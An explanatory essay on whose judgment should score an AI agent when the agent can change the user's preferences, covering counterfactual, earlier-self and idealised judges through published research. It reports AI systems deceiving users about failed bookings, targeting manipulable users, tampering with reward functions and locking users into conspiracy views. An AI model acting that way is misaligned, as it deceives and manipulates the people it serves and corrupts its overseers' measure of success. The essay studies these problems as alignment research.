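# Autonomy and legitimacy objections to judging people's outcomes by models of them

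## Who judges the agent, and what the objection says

An AI agent is a program that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as ordering groceries or answering messages. Developers commonly train such programs by scoring the results. When an agent helps one person over a long period, the developer has to decide whose opinion sets the score. Because the agent may have changed that person's opinions, some researchers have proposed replacing the person's current opinion with the one they used to hold, would have held without the agent, or would hold if they knew more. The objection is that every such substitute takes the judgment away from the person who has to live with the result.

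In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore those instructions and order her fast food. Suppose the two requests come a year apart, and by December Alice has stopped worrying about her diet, eats what she likes and is pleased with the assistant. She now thinks it did well, though in January she would have been appalled. A developer who wants to train on that year has to decide whether to use Alice's January judgment, her December judgment or someone else's.

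### Reward, and why an agent might change the person

Developers call the score the reward, a number assigned to each step the agent takes. Training adjusts the program so that high-reward behaviour becomes more frequent. The agent need not want anything or know where the number comes from.

If the number comes from Alice, the assistant can raise it by serving her better or by making her easier to please. Training reinforces whichever works. In a second version of the story, Carroll and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, which learns that soothing her worries raises it more than continually urging her to eat well. In another of their examples, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it converts him, and he then scores each further exposure at +100, so over three or more steps the system gets a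 higher total by converting him. Experiments have produced similar behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When its booking tool failed, users marked it down for admitting the failure, and it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, it learned to identify them and behave normally with the rest. Other language models played the users, so the experiment is better evidence of what this kind of training can produce than of how often real people would be fooled.

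The false booking differs from Alice's case in that the lie changed what users believed about the result but not their wish for a ticket. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, writing that a relationship with an AI system can shape both a person's perceptions and their preferences. Learning the facts will correct a user whom the agent has misled, but someone whose values have changed may know all the facts and still approve.

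One remedy is to stop scoring the system by the person's actual responses. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives the example of a system that recommends content. The designer can reward it for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts, rather than the clicks it actually gets. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, but it is still rewarded for finding content that suits the modelled user. This removes a bad incentive, and it also means that a model of the user, rather than the user, determines the system's score.

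### Four possible judges

The judge is the person, or the model of a person, whose verdict becomes the agent's score. Carroll and colleagues have a notation for specifying the judge exactly. They write θ (theta) for a person's cognitive state at a given moment, meaning anything that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. A person in state θ gives each step a reward, and the total for the year is the sum of those rewards. The sum doesn't determine which θ to use. If each step is a month, θ₀ is Alice's state at the start of January and θ₁₂ is her state at the end of December. The last column is invented to show how much the verdicts can differ.

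| Judge | Whose verdict it is | State that does the scoring | What this judge favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual later person | Alice after her year with the assistant, with whatever views she now holds | θ₁₂, for every month | Fast food whenever she asks |
| Earlier-self judge | Alice as she was in January | θ₀, for every month | The strict diet |
| Counterfactual judge | Alice as she would have been if the assistant had not influenced her | For each month, the states she might have been in by then, weighted by their probability | Healthy food, with a takeaway at weekends |
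| Idealised judge | Alice with more knowledge, time and reflection | One chosen state, θ*, for every month | Less salt, and otherwise whatever she likes |

The counterfactual Alice has relaxed a little, as people do with or without an assistant, for example after a friend teases her or a blood test comes back clean. To say what she would have been like, the designer needs a baseline in which the agent does nothing, which Carroll and colleagues call the inaction policy.

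The idealised judge can disagree with everybody. In the table, she thinks most of January's rules were beside the point and December's burgers are too salty. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe this approach, in which the system aims at what a person would prefer if better informed, and perhaps at what they would want after thinking harder. They consider this only a partial solution, because some changes of value leave a person no better or worse informed than before.

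Bob's sum used a judge similar to the actual later person. It counted each step as Bob saw it at the time, which leaves the score just as open to influence.

Existing training methods already imply a choice among these judges, though it is mostly unstated. When chat models are trained on human ratings, people normally rate a response after reading it, which Carroll and colleagues liken to scoring by the later self. Learning a model of someone's preferences and then optimising against it can be read as scoring by the earlier self. Kanwal and Tran (2026) also discuss this choice in *Constructive Alignment* and conclude that the aim of alignment stays underdetermined until somebody specifies which of a person's changing preferences count. They propose limits on how the system may shape what people want, including a cap on how much the person would regret the whole course of events, looking back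 from the state they end up in. The cap gives the actual later person something like a veto.

### Three objections in one

Suppose the developer passes over Alice in December and installs one of the substitutes. The natural protest, "who are they to say?", combines claims about authority, change and authorisation, any one of which can be right when the others are wrong.

The override objection appeals to autonomy. It holds that December Alice has reached a view about her own life and the substitute has no right to set it aside. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) defines autonomy, in its simplest terms, as governing oneself, moved by considerations that are one's own and not simply imposed by others. The entry distinguishes basic autonomy, the standing of a responsible adult who can speak for herself, from an ideal of full authenticity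 that few people, if any, reach. Basic autonomy is enough to rule out unchecked paternalism, which is interference with people for their own good. December Alice presumably has basic autonomy, since most adults do, even though friends and advertisers have influenced them.

Autonomy creates problems for both sides, though, because it also requires independence from manipulation. After a year of soothing, Alice's view may not be fully her own. Philosophers disagree about how to test for this. Theories following Harry Frankfurt require her to endorse her desires on reflection, which December Alice does cheerfully. Other theories consider how she acquired those desires, and under them the soothing counts against her autonomy. A standard objection to the endorsement test is that manipulation can distort her reflection as much as her desires.

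Respecting Alice's choice also differs from serving her welfare. Respecting her choice means letting it settle the matter even when it is bad for her, while serving her welfare means making her life go better, whether or not she chose what does so. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that once an AI system can alter what people want, their purchases and engagement no longer independently show that they are better off. That seems right, but it concerns choices as evidence. Alice's order for a burger is evidence about her good, but it is also a decision about her own dinner, and even if the evidence is poor, it doesn't follow that somebody else may decide for her. Defending the substitute by pointing only to her health therefore does not answer the override objection.

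How much a substitute judge overrides Alice in practice depends on the judge's values. The judge sets the score, but the agent still has to respond to whatever Alice asks. If January Alice had cared a lot about having her latest instructions followed, an assistant trained on her verdicts might well order the burger. In the story she asked for refusals, so her verdicts directly override Alice's choice of dinner in December.

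The freezing objection is that people revise their values, often for good reasons, and a judge who holds them to their old values counts each revision as a loss. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. The objection depends on some changes being permissible, so that a judge is wrong to penalise them. Such changes are usually called legitimate, meaning that they came about by an acceptable procedure, whatever the resulting values. Alice's decision to drop her diet is legitimate if she made it after reading up on her condition, but not if she made it because the assistant hid her test results, even if she ends up with the same menu.

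These are hard to tell apart from the outside. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), on people whose moral judgments shift over time, concludes that a designer has to understand the mechanism behind a shift before deciding whether to follow it. Alice's contentment is not enough to tell them apart either. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, the guidelines for classifying conversations include checking whether users later disown a value or feel that the AI talked them into it, and someone who is happy with their new values shows neither sign.

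Freezing can happen without any override. An agent scored by January Alice might hold her to the diet so firmly that she never changes her mind, which researchers call lock-in. December Alice then agrees with the judge about everything, so nobody has overruled her. The counterfactual judge has nearly the opposite problem. It follows every change that would have happened anyway, so it does not tie Alice to her January views, but it still sets aside the view she actually holds. It also gives no credit for good changes that came about through the agent, so some freezing remains.

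The objection also concerns who appointed the judge. *Legitimacy* (Bagg and Knight, 2014) describes the general question of political legitimacy as why anyone is allowed to tell anyone else what to do. Here legitimacy applies to a judgment instead of a change of values, but it again depends on how the judge got the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes authority as a right to rule, and being good at ruling is not enough to give someone that right. A developer who installs a model of Alice as judge may have excellent intentions and an excellent model, but Alice never gave the model that position. Even if it judges exactly as she would, it lacks her authorization, just as a letter signed in her name without permission is forged even if she would have written the same words.

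So the complaint about authorisation applies even if Alice and her substitute agree completely. It can also disappear while the override remains. Alice might sign a form accepting the judge in January and be overruled by it in December. A state can coerce people, whereas Alice can perhaps switch the assistant off, so the demand for authorisation ought to be somewhat weaker here than it is for government. How much weaker depends on how easily she could stop using the assistant after relying on it for a year.

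### The replies, and an assumption about accuracy

One reply to the objection is that Alice would endorse the arrangement if she thought about it carefully. Another is that she consented to it beforehand, even if she disagrees with a particular verdict. A defender can also say that influence she asked for and can stop differs from influence imposed on her, so a judge may discount only the imposed kind.

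This objection is different from the worry that the model of Alice is wrong. Models of people make errors, and an agent under training pressure may find and exploit them. From here on, unless a particular case requires otherwise, we assume that the judge returns exactly the verdict Alice would give in the relevant state and that the agent cannot game it. Better engineering will not remove anything objectionable that remains under these assumptions.

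Carroll and colleagues also treat people's reward functions, and the way these change, as known. They admit that a real system would have to learn them, but argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because a person's earlier and later preferences conflict even under full knowledge. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) makes a parallel argument about whole societies. Even an AI system that could predict every response to its own deployment would still face the requirement that people can challenge consequential decisions through recognised procedures. The same reasoning applies on the much smaller scale of one user and her assistant, because correctly predicting what Alice would say is not the same as her having said it.

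The assumption that the model is accurate is more plausible for some judges than for others. January Alice existed and gave answers, so a model of her has something definite to match. A model of the idealised Alice can be accurate only if careful reflection would lead her to one set of answers rather than several, which is a much stronger assumption.

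## An agent scored by the user it never influenced

The counterfactual judge comes from work on what Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call reward function tampering. The reward function, the rule that turns events into a score, is usually a computer program, and users can often correct it. An agent that can alter the program, or interfere with the user's corrections, can raise its score without doing its job. One of the paper's remedies is to score the agent by the reward function the user would have ended up with if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless course of action. Manipulating the user then gains the agent nothing, because its actual conduct can't change that reward function.

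### Two worlds and one score

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a gridworld, a board of squares on which a simple simulated agent moves. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two settings, each either +1 or −1, determine what these are worth, and at each step the agent receives

reward = (diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal area).

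The user wants diamonds. The settings initially reward rocks, but if the agent visits the user's square, she changes them to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent can also flip a setting by stepping on its square. An ordinary agent scores highest by getting both settings to +1 and then collecting everything.

To prevent this, the designer chooses a safe policy, a rule of behaviour that training does not adjust. In the gridworld, the rule is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent has learned how the user makes corrections, so it can predict what she would choose if it followed that rule. She would reward diamonds, so the agent collects diamonds. It uses the safe policy only to work out the score and does not have to follow it.

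Everitt and colleagues draw this as a causal diagram with two copies of most of its parts, one for the actual world and one for the world in which the agent follows the safe policy. Both copies begin from the same state. In the actual world, the agent's action A₁ leads to a new state of the board, S₂, and may also affect the settings, Θ₂. Its next action leads to S₃ and Θ₃, and so on. In the other world, the safe policy chooses every action, which produces different states and different settings, Θ̃₂ and Θ̃₃. The reward at time t is R(Sₜ; Θ̃ₜ), which scores the actual board with the counterfactual user's settings.

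We can find the agent's incentives by following the arrows from its actions to its rewards. Its actions affect the actual board, which affects the reward, so the agent can gain reward by moving diamonds. No arrow runs from its actions to the counterfactual settings, so it cannot change them. The actual settings affect the reward only through the agent's later decisions. The agent observes what the actual user has chosen, learns something about what the counterfactual user would have chosen, and acts on it. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the agent's only reason to interfere with the actual settings is to make them more informative about the counterfactual ones.

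Even that reason can lead to bad behaviour. They give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user to find out what she prefers. The result also covers only the agent's incentives, so it does not rule out influence as a side effect of something else.

It also depends on three assumptions: the settings have no direct effect on the rest of the world, they reveal nothing about how the world will develop, and the reward depends on the state of the world, not on the settings at the time. The first assumption is reasonable for a number in a computer's memory, but it fails for a person's preferences, because people act on them. Suppose the Alice who was never influenced would be pleased to see the actual Alice eating vegetables. An assistant scored by this hypothetical Alice cannot influence her, but it can raise its score by getting the actual Alice to like vegetables, since the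 actual Alice will then eat more of them.

### Learning that the agent cannot steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a more general account, which covers any process by which an agent works out its reward function while also acting on it. Such a process takes the agent's whole history of actions and observations and assigns a probability to each possible reward function. The process is riggable if the agent's way of acting changes which reward function it should expect to end up with. It is uninfluenceable if the environment fixes the reward function and the agent's history only provides evidence about which environment it is in. In symbols, there must be a rule η that assigns reward functions R to environments μ, such that

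P(R | history) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | history).

The agent's actions can affect how much it learns about μ, but they have no effect on which reward function goes with it.

In the running example, a child is choosing between banking and medicine and will decide by asking one parent. A banker's career scores 10 if the child is meant to be a banker, and a doctor's career scores 1 if the child is meant to be a doctor. The mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor". If asking the mother also carries a penalty of 1, whichever career is right, then asking her yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father yields 1. A child who maximises the score therefore asks the mother, accepting a certain loss of one point to get the higher-scoring answer and learning nothing about which career is right.

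Uninfluenceable learning rules this out, and it is a stronger condition than the absence of rigging. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss and earn a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the reward if its side loses. It is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so by their definition it has rigged nothing, even though losing is much easier than winning.

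Their envelope example shows how a counterfactual can make a process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago cannot change that reward. If it is told to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own note. If it is told to maximise the reward the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, it again cannot change the answer. It can still write a note, but the note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

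Armstrong and colleagues ran the career example as a small simulation, in which the agent can walk to a parent to ask and then walks to either a pile of money or a stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", an ordinary agent learned to ask neither. While it stayed uncertain, half of the banker's reward counted towards its score, so it went for the money. The counterfactual agent went for the stethoscope. This is an advantage, because an agent that gains by not hearing what people want is dangerous in much the same way as one that gains by changing what they want.

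However, the comparison scored both agents by the counterfactual agent's own standard. That agent's default policy was to walk to the mother, so the correct career was by definition the one she would name. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer, and it averaged 2.45 by the mother's standard, against 5.0 for the counterfactual agent. The designers could have made the father's answer correct by making a walk to him the default, so the counterfactual moves the choice of whom to obey from the agent to its designers.

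### When the user learns something true

A variation on the gridworld shows the override. The agent delivers a diamond, and the user, who has never had one to examine, finds that it is glass. She tests a rock and finds valuable ore in it, so she changes the settings to +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. Nobody has deceived her, and she is right. If the agent had followed the safe policy, it would have stood beside her all day and she would have had nothing to examine, so the counterfactual user still rewards diamonds. The board has one diamond and two rocks.

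| What the agent leaves in the goal area | Score from the counterfactual user, per step | Score from the actual user, per step |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond | +1 | −1 |
| Both rocks | −2 | +2 |

The agent leaves the diamond where it is and ignores the rocks. Everitt and colleagues concede that such an agent "may ignore an actual update to the implemented RF" (the reward function in use) if the user would not have made the update under the safe policy. Their analysis assumes a single intended task that never changes. The user in this variation almost fits that assumption, since she wanted something valuable all along and was wrong about where to find it. Someone whose goals change fits it much less well.

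The agent ignores only the changes of mind that it caused. If a geologist would have told the user about the ore in either world, the counterfactual user switches to rocks and so does the agent. The design is meant to discount all manipulation by the agent, but it also discounts everything the user learns from the agent's honest work. If Alice relaxes her diet because the assistant accurately summarised new medical advice, a counterfactual judge who never saw the summary discounts her change of mind as completely as if the assistant had hidden her test results. The counterfactual shows only whether the agent caused a change, but legitimacy depends on how the agent caused it.

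A more helpful safe policy could fix this. If the policy were to deliver one sample of everything and report honestly on it, the counterfactual user would also discover the ore. This is probably the best available answer for factual discoveries, because honest reporting is easier to specify than good values. But the designer then has to decide what the agent should report, how often and in what words, and those decisions amount to a definition of acceptable influence. The counterfactual was appealing partly because it seemed to make such a definition unnecessary.

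The earlier paper *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a similar limit on human control. In its example, a robot hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later sells drinks to people wearing them. Because the robot earns reward for the sales, it gives everybody a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke fix this by rewarding sales to customers who would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. But if a steward takes the wristband off an adult who is already drunk, the robot still earns reward by serving him, because a check would have given him a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the method is no use for giving people control over the agent "in the actual world and not a counterfactual one".

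### Power over the scheme

Everitt and colleagues' reply relies on a different kind of agent from the same paper. At each moment, this agent plans with its current reward function, as if that function would never change. Because its plans ignore possible changes, it gains nothing by preventing or causing one. If the user changes the function, the agent starts planning with the new one.

They suggest applying this to the learning process as a whole. The agent would use the counterfactual scheme and plan as if it were permanent, so it would have no reason to resist if the user replaced it. If the scheme began to cause trouble, the user could switch to a rule that uses the current settings. In the variation above, the agent ignores the user's verdict on diamonds under the counterfactual scheme, but she can still replace the scheme, and when she does, the agent switches to the rocks.

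This is real authority, similar to that of someone who can dismiss a trustee but cannot instruct him. Its value depends on whether the user knows that the agent is disregarding her verdicts and whether she can change the scheme herself. The gridworld user can see diamonds piling up, but Alice cannot see her assistant's score, and in an ordinary commercial product the developer controls the training. If only the developer can replace the judge, Alice has gained nothing, and the complaint that nobody authorised the judge still applies.

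Her power also applies to all verdicts at once, so to have one respected she has to give up the scheme for the rest. She loses less than it seems, because the agent she is left with also gains nothing by tampering with the settings, given the assumptions about direct effects and about what the reward depends on. But she does lose the agent's ability to plan for corrections. The counterfactual agent can anticipate a correction, whereas an agent that expects its settings to stay as they are may spend the morning collecting rocks and the afternoon removing them after a correction. She also loses the filter on past influence, since her current settings count however she came to choose them.

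If the aim is only to stop the agent from gaining by manipulation, the simpler agent may be enough, and it follows the actual user's latest instructions. A developer who prefers the counterfactual judge must want the planning or the filter, and of the two, the filter is what overrides the actual user.

A manipulated user can also abolish the scheme. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable, and that designers must therefore settle a great deal in advance to make learning uninfluenceable. Everitt and colleagues' combined agent avoids this problem only because it never plans for the scheme to change. Its other activities might still happen to lead Alice to switch off her own protection. That risk seems acceptable in most cases, because the alternative is a scheme she cannot leave.

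### Recommender systems and natural preferences

Researchers have tried versions of this idea on recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or articles people see. In 2022 the usual goal of these systems was engagement, such as clicks, and companies increasingly trained them to maximise it over long periods. Such a system can gain by shifting users' tastes, just as Alice's assistant gained by soothing her. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed predicting those shifts before deployment and penalising a system for causing them.

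They needed a standard for how preferences ought to move. They wrote that the ideal would be how a user's preferences would develop if she could see and process all the available content, instead of the small selection a recommender offers. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so they substituted a recommender that shows items at random, and called the changes that occur under it natural preference shifts. They then trained a system on three equally weighted measures of the user's engagement, judged by her actual preferences at the time, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had under the random recommender. The last two together could outweigh her actual preferences.

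The experiment was entirely simulated. A preference was a direction on a circle, and users started close to 130°. Following a model from economics, they drifted towards preferences they expected to be easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues made users more predictable around 80° and 270°, so that a recommender could increase engagement by pushing them there. They trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise long-term engagement, then trained a version of each with the penalties. The table leaves out the penalised version of the short-term system, which fell between the others on the combined score. The figures are totals averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

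| Recommender | By actual preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalties | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without penalties, the long-term system gathered users in one region of the circle, where they engaged heavily with content they would initially have cared nothing for. With random recommendations, users tended to drift towards the opposite region. The penalties largely prevented the gathering, and the combined score rose from 6.33 to 16.05. Part of that rise was to be expected, because Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised system on the same three quantities that make up the score. The penalised system did about 30% worse when scored by the users' actual preferences.

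Carroll and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the method had no direct access to anybody's preferences, just as no real company does. They trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose, then trained recommenders against that model. Judged by the simulated users' true preferences, the penalised system still scored 15.52, while the unpenalised one scored 3.36. This is good evidence that the method can work when people change in the way the simulated users do. Carroll and colleagues cautioned that they had deliberately built a setting that rewarded manipulation, and that real people have more complicated preferences.

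In the same year, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) described a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that includes the counterfactual reward function as a special case. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Their agent gets credit for the effects of its actions except those that pass through the delicate part, Z. To calculate this, the designer picks a default action ā and works out how Z would develop if the agent took it. The score for any other action a is the reward that a would bring if Z developed that way.

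In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate, so their agent calculates its score as if the person will still be standing there whatever it does. Pushing the person adds nothing to that score, so the agent takes the long path.

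The method also deals with Alice and the vegetables. Everitt and colleagues replace the user's preferences only in the scoring, so an assistant can still gain from how Alice's new tastes change her behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues replace them throughout the calculation, including the prediction of what she will do. The assistant then has no reason to change her tastes, but it plans for someone who may behave differently from her.

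Farquhar and colleagues also argue that it may be unethical for a designer to rank people's political views or preferences. A path-specific objective lets a designer discourage manipulation without saying which preferences are better. This is a serious advantage, and it partly answers the charge of paternalism. But the designer still has to decide which parts of a person count as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge is a complicated ethical decision.

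They tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which seeing a topic always made users more interested in it. They treated these interests as delicate and users' loyalty to the service as acceptable to influence. The path-specific versions slowed the drift in interests without much loss of accuracy, and still let loyalty grow. But interests still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive to change people is therefore enough only if the system's behaviour without that incentive leaves them mostly unchanged. The result also raises a difficulty for natural preference shifts, because a random recommender may influence people too.

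Some of the same researchers were later less hopeful. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, including scoring by natural preferences. They found that scoring this way gives no credit for improvements that an AI system brings about. It can also still reward harmful influence, because a person's natural preferences may favour a course that changes the actual person for the worse. For example, a man might long to be a poet but hate it once he became one.

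### What "without the agent" means after ten years

All these designs compare the user with someone who did not have the agent, or had a harmless version of it. The comparison is easy to understand after a week, but suppose Alice has used her assistant for ten years. It found her job and her flat, and she met her husband at work. The counterfactual Alice lives in another city and has never met him. Everitt and colleagues' diagram uses the counterfactual preferences to score the actual state of the world, so this other Alice judges how well the assistant has served a marriage and a career she never had. Even if the model is exactly right about her verdict, it is hard to see why it should count for more than the verdict of the Alice who is living that life.

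The 2024 formula also averages over more than one counterfactual Alice. They mostly agree after a month, but after ten years half might score a move to the country at +10 and half at −10, which averages to 0. The assistant would then get no guidance about the move, even though the actual Alice may have a firm view on it.

The phrase "without the agent" also leaves open what Alice had instead. In the envelope example nobody turned the agent on, in the gridworld the agent stands beside the user, and in the recommender experiment it shows things at random. Without her assistant, Alice might have seen a dietician or used another company's assistant that soothed her in the same way. If most people come to use some assistant, the second possibility will often be likelier, and the supposedly uninfluenced judge will be free of only one product's influence. A designer can stipulate that the user had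 no assistant at all, but for someone who has used assistants since childhood, the judge would then be a person with a very different upbringing.

Most of this trouble comes from starting the comparison on the day Alice first used the assistant. Farquhar and colleagues restart it at each decision. They take the delicate part as it is at that moment and ask how it would develop from there under the default. The assistant therefore always plans for the woman Alice has become, and leaves out only its effects on her from now on. It still gains nothing by changing her, because every plan leaves out the benefit of doing so.

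Restarting the calculation each day has a drawback, which appears in a version of the ice-cream example where the agent moves at random 10% of the time. Sometimes it accidentally knocks the person into the river, and it then takes the short path because the calculation now starts from the person's actual position. Similarly, an assistant might make Alice careless about her diet as a side effect of being pleasant company, and the next day's calculation would start with a careless Alice. Over ten years such effects could change her a great deal, even if the assistant never gained from them. Restarting each day overrides her very little, but it accepts those changes. Starting from the day she first used the assistant keeps them out of the score, but the scoring is then done by a hypothetical Alice who never used it and whose life has little in common with the real Alice's.

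## An agent scored by the user's first preferences

The earlier-self judge scores everything that follows by the preferences Alice had on the first day. That Alice was real and could tell the developer what she wanted, whereas the counterfactual Alice is a stranger after ten years. The developer therefore needs no theory of how Alice would have developed on her own. The drawback is that nothing she learns or decides after the first day affects the score.

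Carroll and colleagues worked out the consequences in 2024 with a set of invented examples, most of them small enough to check by hand.

### A person who can change

Researchers usually describe a trained agent's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and one reward function. Solving it means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. The person appears only as the source of the reward function, which does not change.

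Carroll and colleagues' version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, lets the person change too. It adds a set Θ of evaluative states the person could be in, and gives each state θ its own reward function, R_θ. The rule for what happens next becomes

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ),

which is the probability that the world moves to state sₜ₊₁ and the person to state θₜ₊₁, given the present state of both and the agent's action aₜ. One action can therefore change both Alice's dinner and her opinion of it.

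Each θ has its own best policy. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every θ the person could reach. Paying Alice's electricity bill is unambiguous if all her possible selves want it paid. But her possible selves disagree about fast food, so the model gives several best policies and no way to choose between them.

Carroll and colleagues argue that a designer cannot avoid choosing a judge by treating θ as one more fact about the world and writing a single reward function that covers every case. The function must still use somebody's evaluation of each step. If it uses the person's state at the time, the designer has already picked a judge, and a questionable one. They also prove that once the designer has picked an objective, an ordinary Markov decision process can express it. The model makes the choice of judge explicit but leaves it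 to the designer.

The earlier-self judge corresponds to what they call the initial-reward objective. The agent maximises the expected value of

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ₀(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁, s_H),

where H is the number of steps. The same θ₀ scores every term. If each step's score came from the person's state at that step, the terms would use θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and the sum would add up points awarded by different selves. That makes sense only if ten points from one self are worth as much as ten from another, which philosophers and economists dispute. The initial-reward objective never has to compare selves, which is a real point in its favour.

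### Bob from both sides

A system can convert Bob to conspiracy theories, so he can be in either a natural or an influenced state. If the system shows him a conspiracy theory, he is in the influenced state for the next step, and if it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. He scores the two actions as follows.

| Bob's state | System shows him a conspiracy theory | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
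| Natural | −100 | +10 |
| Influenced | +100 | −100 |

The next table compares a system that shows him conspiracy theories at every step with one that never does, assuming he starts in the natural state.

| Steps | Never show them | Always show them, scored by Bob as he is at each step | Always show them, scored by Bob as he was at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 |
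| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 | −400 |
| 12 | 120 | 1,000 | −1,200 |

When Bob scores each step by the preferences he holds at the time, converting him gives the agent a higher score from the third step onwards. When the original Bob scores every step, converting him always gives a lower score, and the gap widens with each step, so the agent has no incentive to convert him.

Now suppose the developer first asks Bob for his preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist. The same objective awards +100 for each conspiracy theory he is shown and −100 for each step without one. Over twelve steps, showing him one at every step scores 1,200, and leaving him alone scores −1,200. Bob would return to his natural state after one step if left alone, so he remains a conspiracy theorist only because the system keeps him one. The system locks in his preferences without overriding them, since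 Bob likes what he gets.

Bob may still recover by chance, perhaps because a friend talks him out of it. With ten steps left, the recovered Bob would score being left alone at +100 and being shown conspiracy theories at −1,000. The system ignores these scores because it still judges outcomes by his initial preferences. It shows him another conspiracy theory, and he relapses. Freezing his initial preferences has then become an override too, since the system acts against the view Bob held after recovering.

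A system scored step by step would treat Bob much as one scored by his earlier self does. With three or more steps left, it would again accept one score of −100 to collect several of +100. The two systems act differently only near the end. With two steps left, the system scored step by step leaves the recovered Bob alone, because that totals 20 and converting him totals 0, while the one scored by his earlier self still converts him.

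Carroll and colleagues give a less dramatic example, a therapy chatbot whose developer learns a man's initial preferences and trains it to satisfy them over long conversations. If he starts out approving of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them. People often go to a therapist because they want to change, so judging a therapy chatbot by their initial preferences seems especially inappropriate.

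### Why asking again may not help

Carroll and colleagues point out that asking Bob again from time to time and retraining the system on his answers may not be enough, because a person whom the system has locked in will ask for more of the same. Suppose Bob is a conspiracy theorist in January, recovers in March and relapses in April because the system is still working from his January preferences. When the developer asks him in December what he wants, he asks for conspiracy theories. The new model of his preferences is perfectly accurate, but the system behaves as it did before.

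Asking for the user's preferences more often helps with part of the problem. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues consider an agent that is essentially Everitt and colleagues' simpler one, which makes a new plan at every step using the person's current preferences. If Bob recovers in March, the agent detects this and leaves him alone. But while he is a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories, so it still prevents the recovery that would follow if it stopped.

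A developer could instead switch the system off for a while before asking. In the model, one step of inaction brings natural Bob back, and he would give a different answer. Real people may take much longer to recover from a year of persuasion, if they recover at all, and they would have to do without the system in the meantime. The pause also reintroduces a version of the counterfactual judge, because the developer is trying to find out what Bob thinks without the system's influence.

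Lock-in can involve something much less sinister than a conspiracy theory. Carroll and colleagues describe a thought experiment based on Overcooked, a video game in which players put onions into pots and deliver the finished soup. A person plays alongside a robot and cares about the team's score and which job they do themselves. Doing a job makes them like it more. If their liking for onions runs from 0 to 1, each onion they handle moves it half the remaining distance to 1, so it goes from 0 to ½ and then to ¾.

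The person starts at 0, caring only about deliveries. They wander over to a spare supply of onions and could carry one back to a pot with almost no effort, which would raise the team's score. But they would then enjoy working with onions more and want to spend more of the game on it, so they would make fewer deliveries. That is a loss by their original standard, so a robot scored by that standard would gain by blocking their way to the pot. Nobody has manipulated this person, and coming to like a kitchen job is about as innocent as a change of preference can be. The case supports the freezing objection better than Bob's does, because hardly anyone would say the robot was protecting the person from anything.

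### When the first ambition changes the person

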